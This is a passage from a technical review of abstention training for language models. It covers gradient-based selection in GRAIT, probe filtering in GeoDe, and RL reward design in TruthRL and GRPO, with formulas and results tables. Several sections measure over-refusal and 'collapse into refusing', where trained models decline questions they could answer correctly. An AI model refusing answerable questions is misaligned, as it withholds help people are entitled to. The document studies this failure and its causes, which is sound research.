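Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. For one unknown question, the gradient of the loss on a refusal is (2, 1), and for another it is (1, 2). Their inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so a gradient step on the first question lowers the loss on the second by about 0.4. For a known question, the gradient of the loss on the correct answer is (−1, 1). The inner product of this gradient with (2, 1) is −1, so the same step raises the loss on the known question by about 0.1.

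The formula holds for small steps of plain gradient descent on one example at a time. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient. *LESS* (2024), the data-selection method from which GRAIT borrows its gradient features, accounts for this rescaling. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS also compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. GRAIT uses raw inner products, so an example can rank highly just because its gradient is long. Gradients tend to be long when the model gives a refusal very low probability.

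### How GRAIT selects and weights refusals

GRAIT first measures correctness as CRaFT does, with a knowledge threshold of 0.5. It then computes a gradient $g(x)$ for every question with "I don't know" as the target, even for questions the model can answer. Let $\bar{g}_{\text{unk}}$ be the average of these gradients over the unknown questions and $\bar{g}_{\text{known}}$ the average over the known ones. The refusal influence of an unknown question is

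$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = g(x) \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{unk}},$$

and GRAIT keeps the questions with the highest values. These are the examples whose refusals should carry over best to other unknown questions. For the known questions it uses no gradients and simply keeps those with the highest correctness. As in CRaFT, the training set has four refusals for every answer.

An example that teaches refusal well on unknown questions may also teach it on known ones. GRAIT therefore weights each selected refusal by its "stable influence", the effect on unknown questions minus the effect on known ones:

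$$I_{\text{sta}}(x) = g(x) \cdot (\bar{g}_{\text{unk}} - \bar{g}_{\text{known}}), \qquad \omega(x) = \frac{e^{I_{\text{sta}}(x)/\tau}}{\text{mean of } e^{I_{\text{sta}}/\tau} \text{ over the selected refusals}}$$

The loss on each refusal is multiplied by $\omega(x)$, while answers have a weight of 1. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.05, controls how much the weights vary.

In the two-parameter model, let $\bar{g}_{\text{unk}}$ be (1, 2) and $\bar{g}_{\text{known}}$ be (1, 0). Refusal examples with gradients (2, 1) and (0, 2) both have a refusal influence of 4, so they rank equally in the selection. But only the first pushes known questions towards refusal, because its inner product with $\bar{g}_{\text{known}}$ is 2 and the second's is 0. Their stable influences are therefore 2 and 4. With $\tau = 2$, to suit these large numbers, the weights are 0.54 and 1.46.

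One of the derivation's two stated assumptions is that known questions have the same distribution in the training and test data, and that unknown questions do too. Training on TriviaQA and testing on Natural Questions violates this assumption, so the derivation doesn't guarantee gains on held-out domains, and any gains there have to be shown by experiment.

The other assumption is that the average gradient for refusals is orthogonal to the average gradient for correct answers. On MMLU with Llama 2 7B Chat, the inner product of the two averages was 0.008. The inner product of the answer average with itself was 0.103, and that of the refusal average with itself was larger, so the cosine similarity between the two averages was less than 0.08. This supports the assumption for this model and dataset.

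However, to include over-refusal in the formula, the proof also assumes that when the loss on refusing a known question falls, the loss on answering it correctly rises by the same amount. This is hard to reconcile with orthogonality, under which a step towards refusal barely changes the average loss on correct answers. So the weights are better seen as a reasonable heuristic than as a consequence of the theory.

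### What GRAIT achieves

The experiments use the same models and datasets as CRaFT's. Each cell below gives the percentage correct, the percentage wrong and the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), on which an untuned model scores 0. The scores for Llama 2 on Natural Questions come from the formula, because some of the published ones don't match it. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the results were:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | ARC-c (held out) | Natural Questions (held out) |
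|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 36.4 / 38.9 / 3.9 | 37.1 / 21.7 / 11.5 | 44.4 / 35.7 / 2.6 | 19.8 / 34.8 / 5.6 |
| R-Tuning | 44.5 / 39.6 / 11.3 | 52.2 / 35.9 / 10.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 11.1 | 22.6 / 60.9 / −2.2 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 / 36.4 / 12.5 | 47.8 / 28.1 / 14.8 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 12.6 | 26.7 / 62.0 / 1.5 |
| GRAIT | 43.5 / 27.1 / 20.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 / 22.0 | 55.2 / 26.5 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 49.7 / 0.6 |
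| GRAIT, R-Tuning's selection | 44.7 / 39.8 / 10.3 | 52.4 / 36.5 / 9.6 | 55.4 / 37.9 / 11.0 | 23.9 / 63.5 / −1.9 |
| GRAIT, no weights | 42.8 / 26.5 / 20.0 | 41.9 / 18.1 / 20.6 | 54.1 / 26.7 / 22.8 | 20.1 / 48.3 / 0.5 |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they were:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | ARC-c (held out) | Natural Questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 50.0 / 17.0 / 15.7 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 12.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 / 5.6 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 5.0 |
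| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 20.4 | 56.6 / 28.3 / −0.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 25.1 / 74.9 / −25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 34.0 | 57.8 / 27.7 / 2.0 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 21.4 | 27.0 / 57.6 / −12.0 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 / 36.4 | 55.3 / 18.3 / 18.5 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 34.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 / −4.4 |
| GRAIT, R-Tuning's selection | 64.1 / 21.4 / 20.9 | 57.5 / 28.7 / −0.2 | 79.3 / 16.4 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 75.0 / −25.0 |
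| GRAIT, no weights | 49.6 / 7.0 / 35.5 | 54.3 / 18.3 / 17.4 | 69.1 / 8.6 / 33.6 | 21.6 / 39.1 / −4.8 |

GRAIT beats CRaFT in seven of the eight comparisons, but its lead on open-ended questions depends on how CRaFT was trained. For the open-ended datasets, *GRAIT* retrained the baselines with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, CRaFT's four scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were 1.3 to 5.9 points higher than GRAIT's scores in this comparison. The retrained R-Tuning baseline also looks faulty, because with Llama 3 it refused none of the Natural Questions, although four-fifths of its training examples were refusals.

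The best held-out evidence for GRAIT is on ARC-c with Llama 2, where it gave 11.6 points fewer wrong answers than R-Tuning and only 0.6 points fewer correct ones. Changing R-Tuning's refusal threshold would probably not produce this result, because even pure guesses on four-option questions are right a quarter of the time. With Llama 3, a different threshold could explain most of the gain. On the $d'$ scale used for the Idk models, R-Tuning scores about 1.2 on ARC-c and GRAIT about 1.3. If R-Tuning refused as many known questions as GRAIT did, its THS would be about 33, nearly the same as GRAIT's 34.3. This estimate is rough because R-Tuning refused very few of the questions Llama 3 could answer.

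For both models, asking the untuned version to admit ignorance worked better on Natural Questions than training it with GRAIT. After GRAIT training, 36% of the answers Llama 3 attempted were correct, compared with 40% for the untuned version.

GRAIT also doesn't solve over-refusal. On MMLU, Llama 3's correct answers fell from 66.8% before tuning to 50.4%, lower than with CRaFT or R-Tuning. One likely reason is that the refusal examples that teach the most about unknown questions are mostly the same ones that do the most damage on known questions. The correlation between the two effects was 0.886.

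The weights help slightly. They raised the share of correct answers in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, with little change in errors. Selection accounts for nearly all of the gain over R-Tuning, but not necessarily the selection by gradients. *GRAIT* also varied how it chose the known questions, with these results for Llama 3:

| Known questions used | MMLU | ARC-c |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4 / 6.9 / 36.4 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 34.3 |
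| Random | 61.4 / 20.5 / 20.0 | 78.7 / 15.6 / 14.2 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 / 25.3 / 12.9 | 79.7 / 19.0 / −0.2 |

When its known questions are chosen at random, GRAIT scores 20.0 on MMLU, no better than R-Tuning's 20.4. So choosing refusals by gradient achieves little on MMLU unless the known questions are also clear cases, which can be found from the model's outputs alone. It would be useful to test the clearest known questions with randomly chosen refusals, but that experiment is missing. The version of GRAIT that uses R-Tuning's selection can't replace it, because that version may have changed how both the known questions and the refusals were chosen.

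Comparing GRAIT with CRaFT is the closest substitute for that experiment. CRaFT also keeps the known questions the model is most certain about, but it chooses refusal examples by low certainty. GRAIT leads by 12 to 13 points on ARC-c, so the gradients probably contribute something.

Other settings matter less. Varying the knowledge threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the MMLU score only from 37.4 to 36.3, and values of $\tau$ from 0.01 to 1 gave scores between 35.5 and 36.6.

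### The cost of computing gradients

Finding the best training examples directly would require training on each one separately and measuring the change in loss on every test question. With 14,079 MMLU training questions and 1,540 test questions, this would take about 22 million measurements. The inner products need only one gradient per question, so the work grows with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. GRAIT reduces the work further by taking its averages from the training questions and by using LoRA and random projections to shorten the gradient vectors.

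Computing gradients still takes much longer than ranking examples. *LESS* took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU to compute gradient features and less than a minute to select the data. In the experiments of *LESSER* (2026), computing features took 97% to 99.7% of the total computation for LESS and the fine-tuning that followed. GRAIT should need less computation per question because it doesn't follow gradients through training, whereas that version of LESS computed them at four checkpoints. LESSER uses only output-layer gradients, which need no backward pass through the model, and it computed features 4.4 times as fast as LESS did at a single checkpoint. A similar shortcut might work for GRAIT.

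### The gray zone

GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, targets the errors that arise when a question is labeled known or unknown from a single answer. The label can be wrong because the model guessed correctly or because it gave a correct answer in an unexpected format. When An and colleagues plotted the hidden states for known and unknown questions, the two groups separated at the extremes but overlapped in the middle. They call this overlap the gray zone and remove the questions in it from the training data.

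GeoDe finds the zone with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each, and logistic regression learns to predict from the hidden state $x$ whether the answer was correct:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between predicted "known" and predicted "unknown". The signed distance of a question from it is

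$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

If hidden states have two dimensions, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, a question at (3, 2) is 12/5, or 2.4, from the boundary, well within the known side. A question at (1, 0.6) is 0.4/5, or 0.08, from the boundary, so a tiny change in its hidden state could move it across.

GeoDe then computes this distance for the remaining TriviaQA training questions, about 77,622 of them, and keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary on either side. The probe also determines the training target, which is the correct answer from the key for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for those on the unknown side. If the probe confidently misclassifies an unknown question as known, the model trains on an answer it doesn't know.

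One version of GeoDe takes the hidden state at the last token of the question, and the other takes it at the end of the model's own answer. The first version needs much less compute than labelling by sampled accuracy, because it doesn't require sampling answers to the questions in the fine-tuning set.

### GeoDe's results

An and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and averaged the results over three random seeds. One baseline, Probe-Tuning, labels questions with the same kind of probe but doesn't filter them by distance. An and Xu's score combines F1 scores for answering and for refusing. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because they are hard for GPT-4.

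| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (held out) | SciQ (held out) | SimpleQA (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: refusal prompt | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3: R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3: Probe-Tuning, question | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3: GeoDe, question | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3: Probe-Tuning, answer | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
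| Llama 3: GeoDe, answer | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3: refusal prompt | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3: R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3: Probe-Tuning, question | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3: GeoDe, question | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3: Probe-Tuning, answer | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3: GeoDe, answer | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

Both versions of GeoDe beat R-Tuning on every dataset, but for Qwen3 the gains on held-out datasets are only 0.5 to 2.9 points. GeoDe's lead over a simple prompt is also small there, at 0.2 to 4.0 points. Llama 3 gains more, perhaps because the prompt and R-Tuning left it more room to improve. With smaller Qwen3 models, GeoDe beat R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons, losing only with the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions (53.8 against 54.1).

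On TriviaQA, GeoDe using the question's hidden state gave Qwen3 an F1 score of 77.7 for answering and 77.4 for refusing, compared with 75.0 and 71.7 for Probe-Tuning. Since both scores were higher, the gains don't seem to come only from a change of threshold. On unanswerable questions about invented entities, Qwen3 refused about 94% of the time with GeoDe and 78.2% with R-Tuning, although that test can't detect over-refusal.

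### Separating the labels from the filter

GeoDe changes both the source of the labels and the choice of questions. The Probe-Tuning baseline changes only the labels, which helps separate the two effects. Across the 16 comparisons in the table, switching from R-Tuning's labels to the probe's raised the score by only 0.4 points on average, and it lowered the score about as often as it raised it. Adding the distance filter, which discards borderline questions, raised the score in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. So most of the benefit comes from the filter rather than from better labels.

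Much of that benefit may not require looking inside the model. The baseline in which An and colleagues keep only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers filters by outputs alone. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B, with the probe reading the question:

| Source of labels | Questions kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Random | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Ten answers | All ten right or all ten wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
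| Probe | Random | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Probe | Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Probe | Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Probe | Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Filtering by ten sampled answers gives nearly half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning on both datasets. It also matches or beats the version of GeoDe that uses the answer, which scored 75.6 and 60.0. The main advantage of hidden states may be that they take less compute, since a probe needs only one pass over each question instead of ten sampled answers.

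Qwen3's score on TriviaQA depended on how many questions the filter kept. It was 77.6 with a quarter of them, 75.6 with half, which is close to R-Tuning, and 68.1 with only 6.25%. An and colleagues attribute the lowest score to too little data. In a separate experiment with a fixed 20,000 examples, training on a larger share of answers rather than refusals led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones. A filter that changes this share will therefore also shift the threshold for refusing.

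An and colleagues attribute the harm from borderline questions to noisy labels. The probe is indeed unreliable on these questions, with an AUROC below 0.6, close to chance, for the tenth nearest the boundary. Yet Qwen3 scored less than two points lower when trained only on the nearest quarter than it did with R-Tuning. Random labels would probably have done far more damage, as they did in Kang and colleagues' control experiment. GeoDe's labels may do less harm because they always follow the probe's boundary, even where the boundary is wrong about correctness. This still gives the model a consistent rule to learn, though it has to pick up slight differences between questions near the boundary.

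Internal labels look more useful for long answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the source of the Probe-Tuning idea, had models write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, then filtered the claims before training on the text. One filter kept claims that a reference document supported, and the other kept claims that a probe classified as true. Training on the probe-filtered text led to a higher share of supported claims in all nine combinations of three models and three domains, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, even though that text was less accurate. The experiments controlled for the number of claims, but the claims that only the probe filter kept tended to be shorter and less detailed, so part of the gain may come from learning to make safer statements.

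### How far the hidden signal carries

An and colleagues tested GeoDe on a different task by giving the tuned models a passage containing the answer. In a harder version, they added a related passage that didn't contain the answer. The table gives the percentages correct and wrong, An and Xu's score, and the THS calculated from the published rates. The untuned model got 71.2% right with the useful passage alone and 63.8% with both.

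| Method | Useful passage: correct / wrong | An and Xu's score | THS | Both passages: correct / wrong | An and Xu's score | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 61.0 / 11.8 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 50.4 / 15.3 | 62.1 | 23.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, question | 67.3 / 13.0 | 61.0 | 35.2 | 63.3 / 16.8 | 60.8 | 33.7 |
| GeoDe, question | 51.5 / 9.2 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 49.1 / 11.4 | 64.5 | 29.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer | 54.8 / 11.9 | 63.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 / 15.7 | 63.5 | 22.3 |
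| GeoDe, answer | 55.8 / 9.2 | 69.3 | 33.1 | 53.4 / 13.0 | 65.7 | 30.5 |

When the probe reads the answer, filtering increases correct answers and reduces wrong ones in both versions of the test, which a change of threshold can't explain. When the probe reads only the question, filtering reduces correct answers by 14 to 16 points and lowers the THS. The two scores rank the methods differently because An and Xu's score gives no credit for a correct answer to a question the untuned model got wrong. Probe-Tuning on the question, which does no filtering, has the highest THS in both versions.

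Probes trained on TriviaQA can also predict whether a model will answer other kinds of factual question correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) made this prediction from the model's hidden state at the end of the question. They took the difference between the average state for correctly answered questions and the average for the rest, and scored each question by its position along that direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.73 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.72 on birth years. A classifier given only a representation of the question's text did better on TriviaQA, at 0.85, but fell to 0.66 and 0.63 on the other two. The hidden states seem to hold information about the model's own knowledge, not just about which topics are hard. Scores were also particularly low for questions to which a model replied "I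 don't know" without being asked to.

Some probes transfer less well. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, performed close to chance on some other datasets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that the performance of probes for whether a question is answerable varied greatly outside their training data. GeoDe avoids part of this problem because it applies its probe only to TriviaQA questions, like those the probe was trained on, so only the fine-tuned model has to generalize to other questions. If a developer wanted to filter questions from a new domain, the probe itself would have to generalize.

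Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the TriviaQA direction transferred poorly to mathematics. It scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K across six models, and more TriviaQA data didn't help. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes on reasoning models transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but not reliably from logical reasoning to mathematics. Developers building refusal data for mathematics would therefore need some graded mathematics problems to train a new probe. They might not need many, since a few thousand questions worked as well as the full TriviaQA set, and 160 gave a usable direction.

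## Rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning

GRAIT and GeoDe select better training questions, but both still fix each target response before fine-tuning starts. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward doesn't need fixed targets. The model responds to a question several times, a grader marks each response as correct, wrong or a refusal, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. At the next step, the grader marks new responses from the updated model. If the model has learned the answer to a question, answering it now earns a higher reward than refusing, without anyone having to relabel the question.

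*KARL* (2026) distinguishes this outcome-based approach from preference-based methods such as RLKF. Xu and colleagues' PPO baseline with fixed rewards was an early outcome-based method.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. Answering therefore pays better than refusing when

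$$p - c(1-p) > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}.$$

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the break-even point is a 50% chance of being correct. If a refusal is penalized as much as a wrong answer ($r = -1$, $c = 1$), the break-even point falls to zero, so the model should always guess. Raising the refusal reward from 0 to 0.5 in the first scheme moves the break-even point to 75%, as does keeping that reward at 0 and raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 3.

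With $r = 0$, a developer who wants a threshold of $t$ needs a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a rule in test instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that the Kalai preprint pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points, although the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

The rewards determine how cautious the model should be, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that the reward for refusing directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. However, changing the penalty for wrong answers generally requires retraining, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tried to avoid retraining by teaching one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, but separate models trained for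 fixed penalties did better.

### How a group of responses becomes a training signal

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response gets an "advantage", which measures how far its reward $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

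Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, groups of eight give these advantages:

| Group | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 3 wrong, 3 refusals | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 3 correct, 2 wrong, 3 refusals | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 1 wrong, 7 refusals | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
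| 8 refusals | – | 0 | – |

In the first group, fewer than half of the attempts are right, so training encourages refusal. If one of the wrong answers were correct instead, training would discourage refusal. The reward for a refusal is 0 in both cases, but its advantage depends on how well the model currently does on the question.

In the last group, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. If a model attempts a question only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will be all refusals. The model may well be able to answer the question, but training will rarely sample an attempt to reward. Groups of eight wrong answers also have no effect, so GRPO, like PPO in RLKF, needs a model that sometimes refuses.

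The penalty for errors, $c$, also has no effect on the advantages when every response in a group is an answer, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a version of GRPO without the division.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a related problem when refusals dominate. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{7}$ when it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ when it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The break-even accuracy therefore returns to 50%. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, may train the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

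### TruthRL

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on three other datasets as well: Natural Questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The two-way reward in the table gives −1 to refusals as well as errors. Each cell shows the percentages correct and wrong for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents:

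| Method | CRAG | Natural Questions (held out) | HotpotQA (held out) | MuSiQue (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 40.1 / 44.5 | 43.9 / 49.2 | 34.0 / 53.9 | 10.5 / 64.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.9 / 71.1 | 30.8 / 69.2 | 30.5 / 69.5 | 9.1 / 90.9 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 / 39.5 | 25.9 / 42.5 | 23.2 / 26.7 | 4.5 / 25.2 |
| RLKF | 32.2 / 32.8 | 33.2 / 37.9 | 27.3 / 31.8 | 6.9 / 36.2 |
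| Two-way reward | 42.8 / 57.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 16.4 / 83.6 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 / 16.3 | 43.8 / 30.9 | 33.2 / 18.9 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

On Natural Questions, TruthRL removed more than a third of the untuned model's errors and kept nearly all of its correct answers. The two-way reward, by contrast, almost eliminated refusals.

R-Tuning's low share of correct answers comes mostly from fine-tuning itself, which lowered that share by 11 points on CRAG even without refusals. One can allow for this by comparing R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, and TruthRL with the two-way reward. Assuming that allowing refusals changes only which questions the model answers, TruthRL is better at telling which questions to refuse. Its $d'$ is about 1.9 on CRAG, compared with 1.1 for R-Tuning, and about 1.2, 1.4 and 0.9 on the three held-out datasets, compared with 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6.

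This is still not a clean comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised tuning, because Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning baseline learned to give reference answers directly, while TruthRL's model reasons before answering. On GSM8K, with no mathematics in the training data, R-Tuning got 2.4% right and refused 91.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning got 16.3% right. TruthRL got 84.6% right, slightly more than the untuned model's 83.0%. The loss of step-by-step reasoning probably explains most of the gap between the supervised models and TruthRL.

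Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, this time giving the model retrieved documents:

| Reward for refusing | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.1 points and the rate of wrong answers by 3.6 points. The model had therefore been getting about 63% of the newly refused questions right, which lies between the two break-even points, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the best score, but that score is the correct rate minus the wrong rate, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize.

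*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed threshold of one half ignores how hard each question is. It adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of every refusal, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts in the group that are correct. But GRPO already encourages refusal when $\hat{p}$ is below one half and discourages it when $\hat{p}$ is above, as in the groups of eight, so the added term strengthens this signal without moving the threshold. In single training runs, TIAR had a higher F1 score for refusals than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, little more than half.

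Terven and colleagues had less success with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it on 504 TriviaQA questions with rewards of $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and $-\tau$ for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the probability of being correct exceeds $\tau$. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the untuned model scored −0.141 on new TriviaQA questions when the prompt stated the threshold. The best of four training recipes scored +0.009, slightly above the 0 that a model would get by refusing every question. On held-out Natural Questions, that recipe scored −0.023, which is worse than refusing every question.

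Which recipe scored higher also changed across three random seeds. Keeping the original model and training a separate copy to judge its answers gave a better score on TriviaQA (+0.042), but its score on Natural Questions was also below zero.

### Does grading the current model solve stale labels?

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides good direct evidence on rewarding abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for an error. The untuned model got 70.1% of its attempts right, which makes the break-even penalty 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They set the penalty 25% higher, so answering lost points on average at the start. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy had passed the 75% needed to break even, and after 100 steps it still answered 94% of held-out problems. Labels taken from the untuned model would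 have missed this improvement.

Another of the paper's experiments isolates the effect of current grading. The model judged whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. It could claim that the statement followed, for a small guaranteed reward, or try to show that it didn't, for a larger reward if a checker accepted the attempt. The guaranteed reward stands in for the reward for refusing. At the start, an attempt earned on average 95% as much as the guaranteed reward.

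In a control condition, attempts were rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, regardless of how good they became. All four control runs collapsed into making the safe claim. All four runs with the real checker also drifted towards the safe claim, but then recovered and ended up giving the riskier verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where that verdict was correct.

To test the effect of stale labels on factual questions, Wei and colleagues added the fixed 256-sample labels from their version of R-Tuning to TruthRL. On questions labelled unknown, a refusal earned +1 and anything else earned −1, even a correct answer the model had learned since the labelling. The average score over the four datasets fell from 25.6 to 23.2, and the share of correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the static labels. The higher reward for refusing could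 also have contributed, but the result gives no reason to keep the labels.

The TruthRL paper also tests an intermediate approach, relabelling between rounds of training. The starting DPO model had an average score of −10.1, and four successive rounds of rebuilding the preference pairs and retraining produced scores of −4.4, −0.1, 12.6 and −2.0. The score rose substantially for three rounds, then fell, and never came close to TruthRL's. This comparison somewhat overstates TruthRL's advantage, because the pairs preferred a refusal only on questions the model always got wrong.

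However, grading at every step, like relabelling between cycles, cannot assess whether the model knows the answer to a question it refuses in every sample, because there are no answers to grade.

### Collapse into refusing

When Bottman and Oblomkov set the penalty at four times the break-even value, the model almost stopped answering. At that penalty, answering was worthwhile only if the model was at least 90% accurate, but its accuracy peaked at 77% in one run and 80% in the other. In both runs, the model ended up refusing at least 99% of held-out problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

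With penalties below the break-even value, the model refused only 1% to 3% of problems and still answered most of those it usually got wrong. These models mostly settled on one policy for all problems, whereas a rational test-taker would apply the threshold to each problem separately.

Che and colleagues explain that when training on hard questions makes a model more likely to refuse them, it also becomes more likely to refuse easy ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. The reward's influence on whether the model answers is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the original model, which should counteract the increase in refusals, shrinks by the same factor.

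They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, where answering every question lost points overall. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

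Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence $\hat{c}$, with the reward

$$R = 2Y + 1 - (Y - \hat{c})^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies a refusal threshold only afterwards. With no refusals in training, there is nothing to collapse into, and the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A separate linear probe read out the confidence, so it isn't clear that a model could state it equally well in words.

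These experiments used a mix of questions designed to make answering lose reward on average, but a negative average reward doesn't always lead to collapse. For example, on CRAG without documents, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 30.6% of questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. After TruthRL, it still answered 24.9% correctly and got 8.7% wrong. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL's penalty of 1 avoids the distortion they found in GRPO.

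A grader that rejects correct answers can train a model to refuse almost every question, even when the penalty for wrong answers is mild. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with a rule-based check, the trained model refused about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. If a grader accepts only a share $f$ of correct answers, and the model is right with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $fp$ exceeds one half. With $f = 0.6$, the model needs to be right 83% of the time, and with $f$ below one half, abstaining always has the higher expected reward. Terven and colleagues also trained with exact matching, which wrongly marked 40 of the 150 responses they reviewed as errors.

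### Abstain-R1: questions that no one could answer

The experiments above use questions that have answers, though the model may not know them. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) instead trains a model to recognize when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, such as a problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. Whether information is missing depends only on the question, so the training labels stay correct as the model changes.

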